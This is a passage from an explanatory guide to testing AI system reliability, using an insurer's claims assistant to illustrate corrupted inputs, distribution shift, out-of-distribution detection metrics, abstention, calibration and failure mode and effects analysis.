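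On average, the models lost 21.8% of their normal score on professional tasks in fields such as law and banking, and 26.4% on tasks in everyday software. GPT-5.6 Sol lost 5.7% and 12.6%, respectively. DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost 46.6% on the professional tasks, while the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 4.4%. Each normal score comes from a single run of 25 tasks, so on the software benchmark a different result on one task changes that score by four points. Many of the smaller differences between models could be due to chance.

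For one model, Hunyuan-3-High, Xu and colleagues compared different changes to the tool descriptions. Making a description false lowered success by 21.1 points, removing a tool lowered it by 5.3, and adding one that did not exist lowered it by 4.3. These are net losses of four tasks out of 19, one out of 19 and one out of 23, too few to rank the changes. The researchers' explanation is still plausible. A call to a missing tool fails visibly, but if a description wrongly claims that a tool reads only certain types of file, every call still works and the agent gets no sign of the mistake.

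Xu and colleagues also read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a task it had solved without the alteration. In 27 of them, the agent never flagged a value or conclusion as possibly wrong. In 13, its first mistake was to accept a corrupted value and use it in later steps. The audit covered only failures, so it cannot show how often the agent noticed a problem and recovered.

### Typing errors

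Users' typing errors can also corrupt inputs. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) simulated these errors in 12 languages, using the keyboard layout of each, and tested 18 open-weight models with up to about 13 billion parameters. At an error rate of 10%, the Qwen models' average score on a reading test fell from just over 50 to about 45, while scores on a test of whether one sentence follows from another were almost unchanged. The Qwen models' average on mathematical word problems fell from about 40 to 27 at an error rate of 70%, which is far higher than in normal typing.

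Zhao and colleagues introduced no errors into numbers, whether written in digits or in words, because changing a number can change the correct answer. That makes sense for measuring how well a model reads, but wrong numbers are the claims assistant's main risk. A misspelt "headlmap" is still recognisable as "headlamp", while a policy number with one wrong digit may belong to another customer. The model cannot detect that error from spelling. Some numbering systems therefore include a check digit, which ordinary code can verify by recalculating it from the other digits.

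Input software can also turn a small typing error into a larger one before the text reaches the model. Many people enter Japanese by typing the sounds in Latin letters, which a program converts into Japanese characters. In an example from *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (Mibayashi and Ohshima, 2026), "sanka" becomes the word for participation, but "sanak" becomes nonsense. Mibayashi and Ohshima tested eleven models on 384 multiple-choice questions. Swapped and mistaken keystrokes consistently lowered accuracy, while the wide forms of Latin letters and digits that Japanese keyboards can produce had relatively little effect.

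All the models in these two studies were fairly small, so the strongest models of late 2026 may lose less.

### Strict rejection or tolerant repair

A system can reject every input that breaks its rules, or try to work out what the sender meant. Jon Postel's 1980 specification for TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, advised programmers to be conservative in what they send and liberal in what they accept. This helped programs by different authors work together. But a sender whose mistakes cause no errors has little reason to correct them, and each receiver may interpret the same mistake differently.

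Language models make it easier to build systems that tolerate changed formats. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (2025), a position paper, argues that these models can translate between data formats with minimal human input and can write conversion code for later reuse. Reusing code is safer than asking the model to interpret every record, because a tester can check the code once on known examples, including numbers written like "1.250,00".

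In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) altered tool interfaces by renaming fields, leaving outdated examples in descriptions and adding similar-looking tools. A validator (ordinary checking code) then examined each call the model Qwen3.5-9B made. If a call was invalid, the model received a list of the errors and one chance to fix the call.

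Retrying with specific error messages and guided repair raised accuracy from 58.0% to 80.5% on a set of 200 tasks, and from 71.7% to 81.3% on a set of 300 conversations. In separate runs, retrying alone added only one or two percentage points, so most of the benefit came from the error messages and guided repair. Repair added an expected 3.5 seconds per task on the 200-task set.

The counts behind these percentages show how far such repair can go. After the changes, the model made 169 wrong calls across the two sets:

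| What happened to the wrong call | Number |
|---|---|
| Validator flagged it and the repair corrected it | 74 |
| Validator flagged it, but the repair was still wrong | 38 |
| Validator flagged it, but the system could not identify the intended tool | 24 |
| Call was valid in form, so no repair began | 33 |

Chattopadhyay and colleagues observed no case in which repair broke a correct call. The design almost guarantees this, because repair starts only after the validator has rejected a call. The 38 unsuccessful repairs pose a greater risk, because a repaired call that passes the validator but is still wrong turns a visible error into a silent failure. Catching the 33 valid but wrong calls requires a range check or a cross-check, since they have already passed a schema check.

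The researchers invented the interface changes and compared them with 11 real changes announced by the software companies Notion and Stripe. Six of the real changes matched directly, three were close, and two were larger reorganisations that the test did not cover. The main results also come from one small model, so they support checked repair in principle but cannot be used to predict its success rate elsewhere.

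Strict rules can reject valid inputs, and a count of wrong answers does not include those rejections. A form that accepts only letters in a surname rejects O'Brien. An upload page that accepts only JPEG files rejects photographs from many iPhones, which save pictures in another format by default. A rule that allows only the digits 0 to 9 rejects the wide Japanese digits that the language models handled with little trouble. These customers have made no mistake, and some of them will give up. When they do, the insurer's accuracy figures may even improve, because its records contain fewer difficult claims.

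Tolerant systems can also treat users unequally. Zhao and colleagues found that models generally handled typing errors less well in languages with less training data. A Tamil speaker might therefore find a tolerant form easier to submit than a strict one, but get wrong answers more often than an English speaker would.

The claims assistant's best response depends partly on where the input came from. If it came from a customer, the assistant can ask "Did you mean €1,250.00?" and wait for confirmation. The repair-price service cannot answer such a question, so the assistant's code should reject an ambiguous price, alert the service's developers so that they can correct the format, and use a fallback such as the second supplier. Automatic repair is reasonable where only one reading is possible, as with wide digits or a JPEG conversion, if the system keeps the original input so that somebody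 can check the repair later.

To find out which people the rules prevent from claiming, the insurer has to record rejected and abandoned claims as well as completed ones, along with the language, device and rule involved. A tester can then run the rejected inputs through a more tolerant version of the system and have a claims handler judge how many that version reads correctly.

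## Inputs unlike the training data

A photograph can pass every format check and still be unlike anything in the damage classifier's training data. Statisticians describe such cases by comparing the probability distribution that produced the training data with the one that produces the data in use. Let X be a photograph and Y its correct damage grade. P(X) is how often each kind of photograph occurs, P(Y) is how often each grade occurs, and P(Y|X) is how likely each grade is for a given photograph. A distribution shift is a change in any of these between training and use.

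Under covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) stays the same. In winter, for example, more customers photograph their cars in the dark. The pictures look different, but a dent that counts as moderate by day still counts as moderate at night.

Under label shift, P(Y), the share of claims in each grade, changes, but P(X|Y), the look of the photographs within each grade, stays the same. Suppose some photographs look equally like moderate and severe damage. In the training data, moderate damage was twice as common as severe damage, so two thirds of these photographs showed moderate damage and the classifier learned to grade them all as moderate. Then the insurer raises its deductible, customers stop claiming for smaller repairs, and severe damage becomes twice as common as moderate damage. The classifier's grade for these photographs is now wrong two thirds of the time. None of them is out-of-distribution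 by itself, so a tester can notice the shift only by comparing the mix of grades over many claims with the mix in the training data.

An input belongs to a new class when none of the classifier's possible answers is right for it, as when a system that grades only cars receives a photograph of a motorcycle. Researchers also call this semantic shift. They call it near out-of-distribution (OOD) when the new class resembles the familiar ones, as a motorcycle resembles a car, and far OOD when it does not, as with a restaurant receipt. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) adds a fine-grained category for very subtle differences, such as those between medical conditions that look alike.

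The type of shift can depend on the list of permitted answers. If the insurer's rules count a burnt battery compartment as severe damage, the correct grade for a photograph of one is on the list, and the shift is covariate. If such cars belong in a separate category for fire hazards that is not on the list, the photograph belongs to a new class.

The probability of a label given an input, P(Y|X), can also change, which researchers call concept drift. If repair prices double, a dent that used to count as light may now count as moderate. The photographs look the same as before, so checking them cannot reveal the change.

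### What is unfamiliar to a language model?

The insurer can compare a new photograph with the ones used to train its image classifier. It cannot make the same kind of comparison for the claims assistant's language model, because the training text is vast and the developer has probably not disclosed it.

*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes one way to test a model on inputs it is unlikely to have seen in training. The researchers trained a small model from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4. They expected the stories to contain no typing errors, so words with typing errors were almost certainly unfamiliar to the model. This makes the experiment clean, but only for a toy model.

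*OODBench* (2026), a test for models that process both images and text, checked its test images for overlap with the training data that model developers had disclosed. It had to exclude every model with private training data or an incomplete list of sources. The method therefore cannot show what is unfamiliar to a closed commercial model.

Testers of such models often use events from after the training cut-off, the date when the training data end. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), every model with enough questions to compare was more accurate on forecasting questions resolved before its cut-off than on later ones, by between 5 percentage points (GPT-5.4 Mini) and 26 (Claude Sonnet). Ranking the models on 94 uncontaminated questions gave a noticeably different order from ranking them on all 208, with a correlation of 0.53 between the two rankings. Because cut-offs differ between models, *WorldReasoner*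 (2026) uses a separate set of exclusions for each one.

A recent test can still contain material from a model's training data, because new web pages can repeat old material, as *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) points out. A steady score across the training cut-off also doesn't show that a model copes with new material. In *Test of Time* (2025), eight leading models did worse on fill-in-the-gap questions based on research papers published after their cut-offs, but not on questions that a language model wrote from the same papers. Having a language model rephrase existing programming problems also removed the drop in scores.

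Testing a model on events that happened after its training reduces the chance that it has memorised the answers, but does not make the inputs different in kind from its training data. Next month's football results, for example, are new to a model, but questions about them closely resemble thousands in its training data.

Private data have a similar weakness. The insurer's old claims files are unlikely to be in the training data unless someone published them or shared them with the developer, but they may closely resemble public ones. A tester can also invent a new type of task, such as grading damage by made-up rules. Such a task is more likely to be unfamiliar to the system, but the results may be poor evidence of how it handles ordinary claims.

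For a deployed system, a declared operating domain is often more practical. The insurer lists the conditions the assistant is meant for, such as passenger cars, photographs taken in daylight and claims in English or German, and treats everything else as outside the domain. A tester can then classify inputs without knowing the training data. But the model's abilities may not match the insurer's intentions, so the tester still has to measure performance both inside and outside the domain. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, warns that language models' performance can drop abruptly on a different language or highly specialised jargon, so changes in language and vocabulary are good places to start testing.

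### Staying accurate and noticing the shift

If the share of photographs taken at night rises, one test can measure how many of the night photographs a classifier grades correctly, and another how many it flags as unfamiliar. People often use "robust to OOD data" to describe good results on either test, but a system can do well on one and badly on the other.

The two aims can conflict. Developers train image classifiers to ignore lighting and camera angle, and a classifier that ignores darkness has little basis for flagging a dark image. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the conflict with outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to give low-confidence predictions on a collection of unrelated images. This technique improved the detection of most new classes but reduced accuracy under covariate shift by more than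 10%.

Whether the system should grade an unfamiliar input or flag it depends on the input. The insurer would rather have night photographs graded than flagged, because they have correct grades. A motorcycle has no correct grade on this scale, so flagging it is the only good response. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark that compared nearly 40 detection methods on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, included a "full-spectrum" test that covers both aims.

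CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, published a summary of research at Stanford that separated five measures of reliability. It illustrates them with a classifier that looks for tumours:

1. accuracy on images from the same kind of scanner as the training images
2. accuracy on images from other hospitals or other makes of scanner
3. ability to flag a type of tumour that was not in the training data
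4. calibration, meaning that of the images given a 1% chance of showing a tumour, about 1% do
5. resistance to images that somebody has altered to deceive the classifier

The Stanford team evaluated more than 500 models that recognised animal species, cancer or types of land use. Almost every change to the training improved only one of the five measures. For instance, adding slightly edited copies of the training images affected accuracy on similar data but did not clearly improve calibration or the models' ability to detect unfamiliar images. The main exception was pre-training, in which developers first train a model on a large, loosely related body of data. It raised the team's combined score by more than 10% but slightly lowered accuracy on familiar images. A supplier's good result on one of these measures is therefore weak evidence about the other four.

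### When a test set stops being unfamiliar

Early benchmarks of accuracy on inputs unlike the training data were built when most image models learned from curated photographs. ImageNet-C (2019) added noise, blur, weather effects and compression damage to clear ImageNet pictures. WILDS collected differences between training and test data that occur in practice, such as a change of hospital, and models were consistently less accurate outside the setting they had learned from.

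Many newer models learned from huge, largely unfiltered collections of web images, which include plenty of blurred and badly compressed pictures. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) found images in LAION, one such collection, with damage resembling that in ImageNet-C. They concluded that most of ImageNet-C is no longer out-of-distribution for models trained at this scale. A high score on ImageNet-C may mean that a model generalises well, or only that it saw similar damage in training.

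They designed six artificial distortions that should be rare even on the web. One rebuilds the picture from small tiles, each a different photograph of similar colour. Another covers the picture with stickers cut from other images. The models had to sort the distorted pictures into 16 broad categories, such as dogs, boats and chairs. These are the results for one large model, before and after further training on the same distortions:

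| Pictures | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Undistorted | 99.8% | 99.2% |
| Uneven brightness in a checkerboard pattern | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Shifted segments and colours ("glitches") | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Overlaid geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Bent vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |

The gains show that the distorted pictures still contained enough information to identify most of the objects. Much of the original difficulty therefore came from how unfamiliar the pictures were.

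Li, Klein and colleagues also tested 19 people. On three of the distortions, including stickers, the best model was far more accurate than the best person. On the other three, they were about equal. A few years earlier, people did much better than models. But the comparison uses the best of 58 models, and people had only 2.5 seconds to look at each picture. The results also cover only accuracy, so they don't show whether the models could detect that the pictures were strange.

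Blurring old photographs may therefore be a poor test of how the claims assistant handles distribution shift, particularly if its classifier started from a model trained on web images. Photographs from a new source, such as a garage that supplied none of the training data, would probably be a better test.

### Three scores for detecting unfamiliar inputs

Most detectors calculate a familiarity score for each input and flag the input if the score falls below a threshold. The simplest such score is the maximum softmax probability, the largest of the shares that the classifier assigns to its possible answers:

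maximum softmax probability = e^(largest z) / (sum of e^z over all grades)

Here z is the raw score the network gives each grade. In the earlier example with raw scores of 2, 1 and 0, the largest share was 67%, so the familiarity score is 0.67. The idea is that a classifier will spread its shares more evenly across the grades when an input is unlike its training data.

Softmax depends only on the differences between the raw scores. Raw scores of 10, 9 and 8 give the same shares as 2, 1 and 0, although the network responded much more strongly. The energy score keeps this information:

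energy = −ln(sum of e^z over all grades)

The energy is about −2.4 for raw scores of 2, 1 and 0, and about −10.4 for 10, 9 and 8. Lower energy suggests a more familiar input, so detectors use the negative of the energy as the familiarity score.

A third approach ignores the grades and looks at the features, the list of numbers that the network computes just before its final layer. The detector finds the average features of the training photographs in each grade, then measures how far a new photograph lies from the nearest average. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how widely the features normally vary:

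squared distance to grade c = (f − m_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f − m_c)

In this formula, f is the new photograph's features, m_c is the average for grade c, and S is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. Suppose there are only two features, which vary independently with standard deviations of 1 and 5. A photograph that differs from the average only on the first feature, by 3 units, has a squared distance of 3²/1² = 9. One that differs only on the second, by 5 units, has a squared distance of 5²/5² = 1, because differences of that size are common for that feature.

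### AUROC and the false-positive rate

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a score separates two groups over all possible thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input has a higher familiarity score than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, with ties counting as half. If three familiar photographs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two unfamiliar ones score 0.7 and 0.3, the familiar photograph has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or 83%, compared with 50% for guessing.

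A deployed detector uses one threshold, so testers also report an error rate at a fixed setting. Most papers define the false-positive rate at 95% (FPR95) as the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts when it is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. Some instead report the share of familiar inputs that the detector wrongly flags when it is set to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones. The two figures can differ considerably for the same detector. The results below use the first definition, under which random guessing gives 95%.

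Recent detectors almost perfectly identify images that are very different from the training data, but are much less reliable on similar ones. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 99.56% and an FPR95 of 4.33% on far-OOD images, using a language model that also processes images. On NINCO, a set of images that are hard to tell from ImageNet's own categories, the detector in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reached an AUROC of 84.16% and an FPR95 of 60.90%, which means it accepted about six in ten of the unfamiliar images.

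These two detectors rely on models trained on very large collections of web images, which may well include the supposedly unfamiliar objects. Here, an object counts as "unfamiliar" if it is outside the list of permitted categories, even if it appeared in the training data.

The simple softmax score is still a common baseline. *AOE* (2026) reports that it has an AUROC of 80.27% and an FPR95 of 54.80% on near-OOD images for CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 categories. In *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), the energy score has a clearly higher average AUROC than softmax on ImageNet (88.24% versus 82.04%). Its FPR95 is only slightly lower (56.55% versus 59.89%), so an insurer that can tolerate few false alarms would gain little by switching to the energy score.

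### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose the claims assistant receives 10,000 photographs, 1% of them unfamiliar. Its detector catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones and wrongly flags 5% of the familiar ones, an FPR95 of 5%.

- Of the 100 unfamiliar photographs, it flags 95.
- Of the 9,900 familiar photographs, it flags 495.

The detector raises 590 alarms, and only 95 of them, or 16%, are right. The errors on familiar photographs dominate because there are 99 times as many of them. The result changes greatly with the share of unfamiliar photographs:

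| Unfamiliar photographs per 10,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 10 | about 500 | 2% |
| 100 | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 450 | 68% |

AUROC does not depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are, so it cannot show what share of a detector's alarms are right. If 1% of photographs are unfamiliar and the detector catches 95% of them, it must flag fewer than 1% of the familiar photographs for half its alarms to be right.

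The detector can be useful even if few of its alarms are correct. If a claims handler's check costs $20, the 590 alarms cost $11,800, or about $124 for each unfamiliar photograph found. If a wrong offer costs $600, the checks pay for themselves when at least 21% of those photographs would otherwise have led to one. This assumes that handlers keep looking carefully even though five out of six alarms are false.

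The example also assumes a better detector than the results for near-OOD images support. With an FPR95 of 60%, close to those results, the detector would catch only 40 of the 100 unfamiliar photographs and still raise 495 false alarms, so fewer than 8% of its alarms would be right.

### Detectors that recognise the test set

Some detectors learn from examples of unfamiliar images. Their test results can be misleading, because a detector may learn to recognise the dataset those examples came from. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured how often this happens.

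They evaluated each detector in two ways. In the first, the detector learned from half of an unfamiliar dataset and they tested it on the other half. In the second, it learned from several other unfamiliar datasets and they tested it on one it had never met. They used 11 existing ImageNet models and six types of model that they trained on CIFAR-100. These are the average AUROC results for three detectors:

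| Detector | ImageNet: same dataset | ImageNet: new dataset | CIFAR-100: same dataset | CIFAR-100: new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance-based score with nothing fitted to unfamiliar images | 89.13% | 89.13% | 80.84% | 80.84% |
| Fitted to 13 summary measures | 92.09% | 90.15% | 85.23% | 80.42% |
| Fitted to all the features | 98.91% | 91.65% | 94.51% | 74.70% |

On ImageNet, fitting a detector to all the features appeared to add almost ten percentage points, but about three quarters of that gain disappeared on a new dataset. On CIFAR-100, the fitted detector did worse on a new dataset than a score that required no fitting. Testing on separate images from the same dataset had concealed this, because it showed only that the detector had not memorised individual images, not that it could recognise novelty.

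The first evaluation is harsher than common practice, since researchers often adjust only one number, using a dataset reserved for that purpose. Lee and Kang found no inflated results in that case. Their criticism therefore applies mainly to detectors with many adjustable parts and little to scores such as the maximum softmax probability.

If an insurer trains a detector to flag unfamiliar kinds of damage in photographs, and collects all the unfamiliar examples from one scrapyard, the detector may learn to recognise the scrapyard's concrete floor instead of the damage. To check for this, the tester has to hold out all the photographs from at least one source. A random sample from every source would not reveal the problem, because the same floor would appear in both the training and test photographs.

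### The objection that detectors measure the wrong thing

Li, Lu and colleagues argue that better benchmarks would not solve the underlying problem. Softmax and energy scores reflect how strongly a classifier favours its known answers, and feature distances measure whether the classifier's representation of an input is unusual. Neither directly measures whether the input came from a different distribution.

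Training does not push a classifier to learn differences that do not help with its task. In one demonstration, researchers trained a classifier on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from images of the three training classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. The training task did not require distinguishing cats from dogs, so their features overlapped.

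A classifier can be uncertain about familiar inputs and confident about unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a classifier may be unsure which label to choose even though the photograph is familiar. Scores based on uncertainty separated such photographs from new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Classifiers were also as confident about striped textures, which belonged to no known category, as about familiar images. Across 14 ImageNet models, scores based on the classifier's outputs had an average FPR95 of over 60%.

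The problem also appears in text. The researchers took a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another and tested it on two other collections of sentence pairs. Its uncertainty scores were almost useless for detecting the unfamiliar data, missing more than 95% of the pairs in the first collection, SNLI, and more than 92% in the second. Missing the SNLI pairs is less serious than missing a new class, because SNLI has the same kind of question as the training data and the model may still have answered many of its pairs correctly.

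Several proposed remedies help only partly. Larger models learn more distinguishing features, but even the largest model in the study, trained on images from across the internet, had more than 5% error that no method based on its features could remove. Selecting the most useful features improved the Mahalanobis results by over ten percentage points on average, but this required examples of the unfamiliar data, and the best features for one dataset could make detection worse on another. This agrees with what Lee and Kang found.

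Adding an "anything else" category to a classifier works if its training examples resemble the inputs that arrive later. In one experiment, a classifier trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", put bottles and cans in the extra category. It often failed to do the same with hamsters and mice, which are more like the familiar classes.

Modeling the training data directly and flagging improbable inputs can fail, as Li, Lu and colleagues show with a simple case. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers that follow a bell curve around 0, and unfamiliar ones follow a bell curve around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Under a perfect model of the familiar data, −2 and 2 are equally improbable. But the unfamiliar source is about seven times as likely as the familiar one to produce a 2, and about 400 times less likely to produce a −2. A detector needs information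 about both sources to treat the two numbers differently.

This is a strong objection to using these scores to identify new classes, but a weaker one if the insurer only wants to know which grades are likely to be wrong. A familiar photograph that falls between light and moderate damage should perhaps go to a claims handler anyway, so flagging it is not a mistake. But the scores still don't help with a burnt battery compartment that the classifier confidently grades as light damage.

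### Can detection be learned at all?

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved that, in several general settings, no algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar data. Learning here means that the algorithm's results approach those of the best available detector as it is given more familiar examples, whichever of the permitted distributions the unfamiliar data comes from.

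Unfamiliar data is hard to detect because the algorithm is trained only on familiar data. If the two kinds of data overlap, the best boundary between them depends on the unfamiliar data, which is missing from training. Even if they do not overlap, many different boundaries fit a finite set of familiar examples, and the unfamiliar data could lie just beyond any of them.

The same researchers found conditions under which their impossibility results do not apply. In an extended version of the work, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), Fang, Li and colleagues concluded that detection is learnable for images that clearly differ from the training images in both content and style. They advise against expecting one detector to work everywhere.

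Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) gave a more optimistic reply in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They used a weaker definition of learnability, which does not require the number of examples to be limited in advance. If every unfamiliar photograph differs from every familiar one by more than a known distance, a detector can accept any photograph within that distance of a training example and reject all others. It never accepts an unfamiliar photograph, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the training set grows. If the familiar photographs also occupy a region of limited size, one can calculate beforehand how many examples are enough.

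They also proved that if the two kinds of data do not overlap but have no minimum distance between them, detection can still be impossible to learn, even under the weaker definition. This disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues.

These proofs concern worst-case guarantees, so they do not rule out detectors that work well on the inputs a system actually receives. They fit the experiments, where detectors do well on distant classes and poorly on near ones. The insurer cannot verify that every future photograph will keep a minimum distance from its training data, but it can test the detector separately on the kinds of unfamiliar input it considers likely or dangerous, such as motorcycles, flooded interiors and burnt batteries, and avoid averaging those results with results from easy cases such as restaurant receipts.

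### Abstention, coverage and selective risk

A familiarity or confidence score is useful only if the system acts on it. The system can do this by abstaining, which means declining to answer, or passing the case to a person, when an answer is likely to be wrong. (The US standards agency NIST uses the term "knowledge limits" for the related idea that a system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for.) Two figures describe the results of abstention: coverage, the share of inputs the system answers, and selective risk, the share of those answers that are wrong.

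Suppose the damage classifier grades 1,000 photographs and gets 100 wrong. The tester sorts the photographs by the classifier's confidence and calculates the results if the system answered only the top 200, then the top 400, and so on. The last column again uses assumed costs of $20 for each case passed to a handler and $600 for each wrong answer.

| Coverage | Wrong grades | Selective risk | Total cost |
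|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 of 200 | 1.0% | $17,200 |
| 40% | 8 of 400 | 2.0% | $16,800 |
| 60% | 22 of 600 | 3.7% | $21,200 |
| 80% | 50 of 800 | 6.3% | $34,000 |
| 100% | 100 of 1,000 | 10.0% | $60,000 |

Passing the fifth of the photographs with the lowest confidence scores to handlers halves the number of wrong grades. With these invented costs, the insurer does best at 40% coverage. If handlers were busier or made mistakes, the best coverage would be higher.

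If confidence were unrelated to correctness, selective risk would stay near 10% at every level of coverage, and abstaining would reduce the number of wrong answers only by reducing the number of answers. The curve of selective risk against coverage therefore shows how well the confidence score separates correct answers from wrong ones.

A selective risk curve measured on familiar data may not hold after a shift. Suppose the classifier wrongly grades ten photographs of burnt battery compartments, all with very high confidence. Adding them to the 200 most confident cases, which had 2 errors, gives 12 errors in 210 and raises the selective risk from 1.0% to 5.7%. Raising the confidence threshold makes this worse, because it removes correct answers before these errors. A tester should therefore draw a separate curve for data from a new source.

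### Calibration and discrimination in agents

The claims assistant as a whole can also report how confident it is. Whether that is useful depends on calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that stated confidence matches the actual success rate, so an agent is right in about 80% of the cases where it says it is 80% sure. Discrimination means that the agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails.

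An agent can have one without the other. Suppose two agents each complete 80 out of 100 claims correctly:

- **Agent A** always states a confidence of 80%. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives no hint as to which 20 claims are wrong.
- **Agent B** states 99% for every correct claim and 90% for every wrong one. It is badly calibrated, but passing on every claim below 95% would catch all 20 errors.

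Agent B is far more useful for deciding which claims to pass to a handler, but agent A is better for estimating how many errors to expect overall.

Rabanser and colleagues measured both properties in the Princeton study. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence. To measure calibration, they grouped the tasks by stated confidence, found the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The calibration score is 1 minus this average. Agent A scores 1.00 and agent B about 0.81. To measure discrimination, they used AUROC to compare the agent's confidence on successful tasks with its confidence on failed ones.

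Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, particularly Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination, an agent's ability to tell which of its answers are wrong, generally improved on the airline tasks of τ-bench. It did not improve noticeably on GAIA's more varied questions, where some of the newest models did worse than earlier ones, so better calibration does not guarantee better discrimination.

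Errors in a benchmark can distort calibration scores. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that confidently gives the right answer appears overconfident. Most agents were better calibrated on the 26 airline tasks that had passed an earlier check for errors than on the full set of 50.

On GAIA, both calibration and discrimination were slightly worse for harder questions, though this varied between models. Neither benchmark was designed to contain unfamiliar tasks, so the results do not show how much either property would worsen on them. The insurer could measure this by collecting the assistant's stated confidence on claims from a new country or a new type of vehicle, and comparing the coverage curve with the one for ordinary claims.

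## Choosing the tests and judging how much they show

The insurer cannot test its claims assistant against every possible outage, format error and unfamiliar photograph, so testers decide which faults matter before they inject any. They usually start by listing what the system depends on and what it assumes.

For the claims assistant, the dependencies include the policy database, the repair-price service and its backup supplier, the payment service, the language model and the claims handlers. The assumptions include a reply within thirty seconds, a full stop before the cents in amounts, a complete list of past claims and a photograph of a passenger car. Reversing an assumption gives a fault to test, such as a late reply or a photograph of a motorcycle. Testers can find undocumented dependencies in logs of the assistant's outgoing calls. They may also find that two services share a weak point.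 If both price suppliers rent servers from the same cloud company, one outage can disable both the normal service and its fallback.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) turns this inventory into a ranked list of failures. The US military published a procedure for it in 1949, and aviation, carmaking and health care later adopted the method. A team takes each component, asks how it could fail, and works forward to the effect on the user. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) contrasts FMEA with fault tree analysis, which starts from an unwanted event, such as a customer receiving two payments, and works back to its causes.

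*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, a paper on the method's use in health care, recommends a team from several disciplines and a flowchart of the whole process. At the insurer, a programmer would know what the code does after a timeout, and a claims handler would know what a wrong offer does to a customer. The team then scores each failure, usually from 1 to 10, on three scales:

- **Severity:** how bad the effect could be.
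- **Occurrence:** how often the fault is likely to arise.
- **Detection:** how likely the existing checks are to miss it, with 10 meaning that they almost certainly will.

Here are three rows of a worksheet for the claims assistant, with invented scores:

| Fault | Effect | Existing check | Severity | Occurrence | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The payment service's confirmation gets lost | The code retries and pays the customer twice | Monthly accounts | 5 | 4 | 5 |
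| A supplier writes a price as "1.250,00" | The code reads €1.25 and the offer is far too low | One price range for the whole catalogue | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| A customer photographs a burnt battery compartment | The classifier grades the damage as light, the customer keeps driving and the battery catches fire again | A handler skims the customer's description | 10 | 2 | 5 |

Each row leads to a test. For the lost confirmation, the tester discards the payment service's reply and counts the payments. For the burnt battery, the tester collects photographs of fire damage and counts how many the classifier grades as light damage.

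In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) drew up a general worksheet for AI systems. For tool failures, it lists causes such as timeouts and changed interfaces, warning signs such as a jump in tool errors, and remedies such as a circuit breaker, which stops calling a service after repeated failures. It also has rows with no counterpart in machinery, such as an agent that keeps reusing outdated entries in its memory.

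Analysing components one by one can miss failures. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No component appears to have failed when examined alone. The team is more likely to find such failures by following a whole case through the flowchart.

The occurrence scores are often guesses. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) improves on this by matching its mix of injected faults to incidents from 1,774 software repositories that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to tools. Such records can indicate which faults developers report most, but not how often each occurs per thousand calls, because developers don't report successful calls. Silent faults, which leave no error message, are probably under-represented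 too. The insurer's own logs are better evidence for faults that do leave an error message.

### The flaw in risk priority numbers

Many teams multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number and start work on the highest:

risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

The double payment scores 5 × 4 × 5 = 100, and the battery fire scores 10 × 2 × 5 = 100, although only the fire is likely to kill anyone. The misread price scores 4 × 3 × 9 = 108, so a team that starts with the highest score would fix it before the other two.

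The scores are ranks, and multiplying ranks has no clear meaning. A fault with an occurrence score of 4 is more frequent than one with a score of 2, but it could be twice as frequent or fifty times as frequent. In the trade magazine Quality Digest, the statistician Donald Wheeler gives an example from car design in which a hazard that engineers might catch before production gets the same number as a cosmetic flaw that they cannot catch at the design stage. He also describes a client who used four levels for each score. The 64 possible combinations produced only 16 different numbers, so many different kinds of problem had to share a number.

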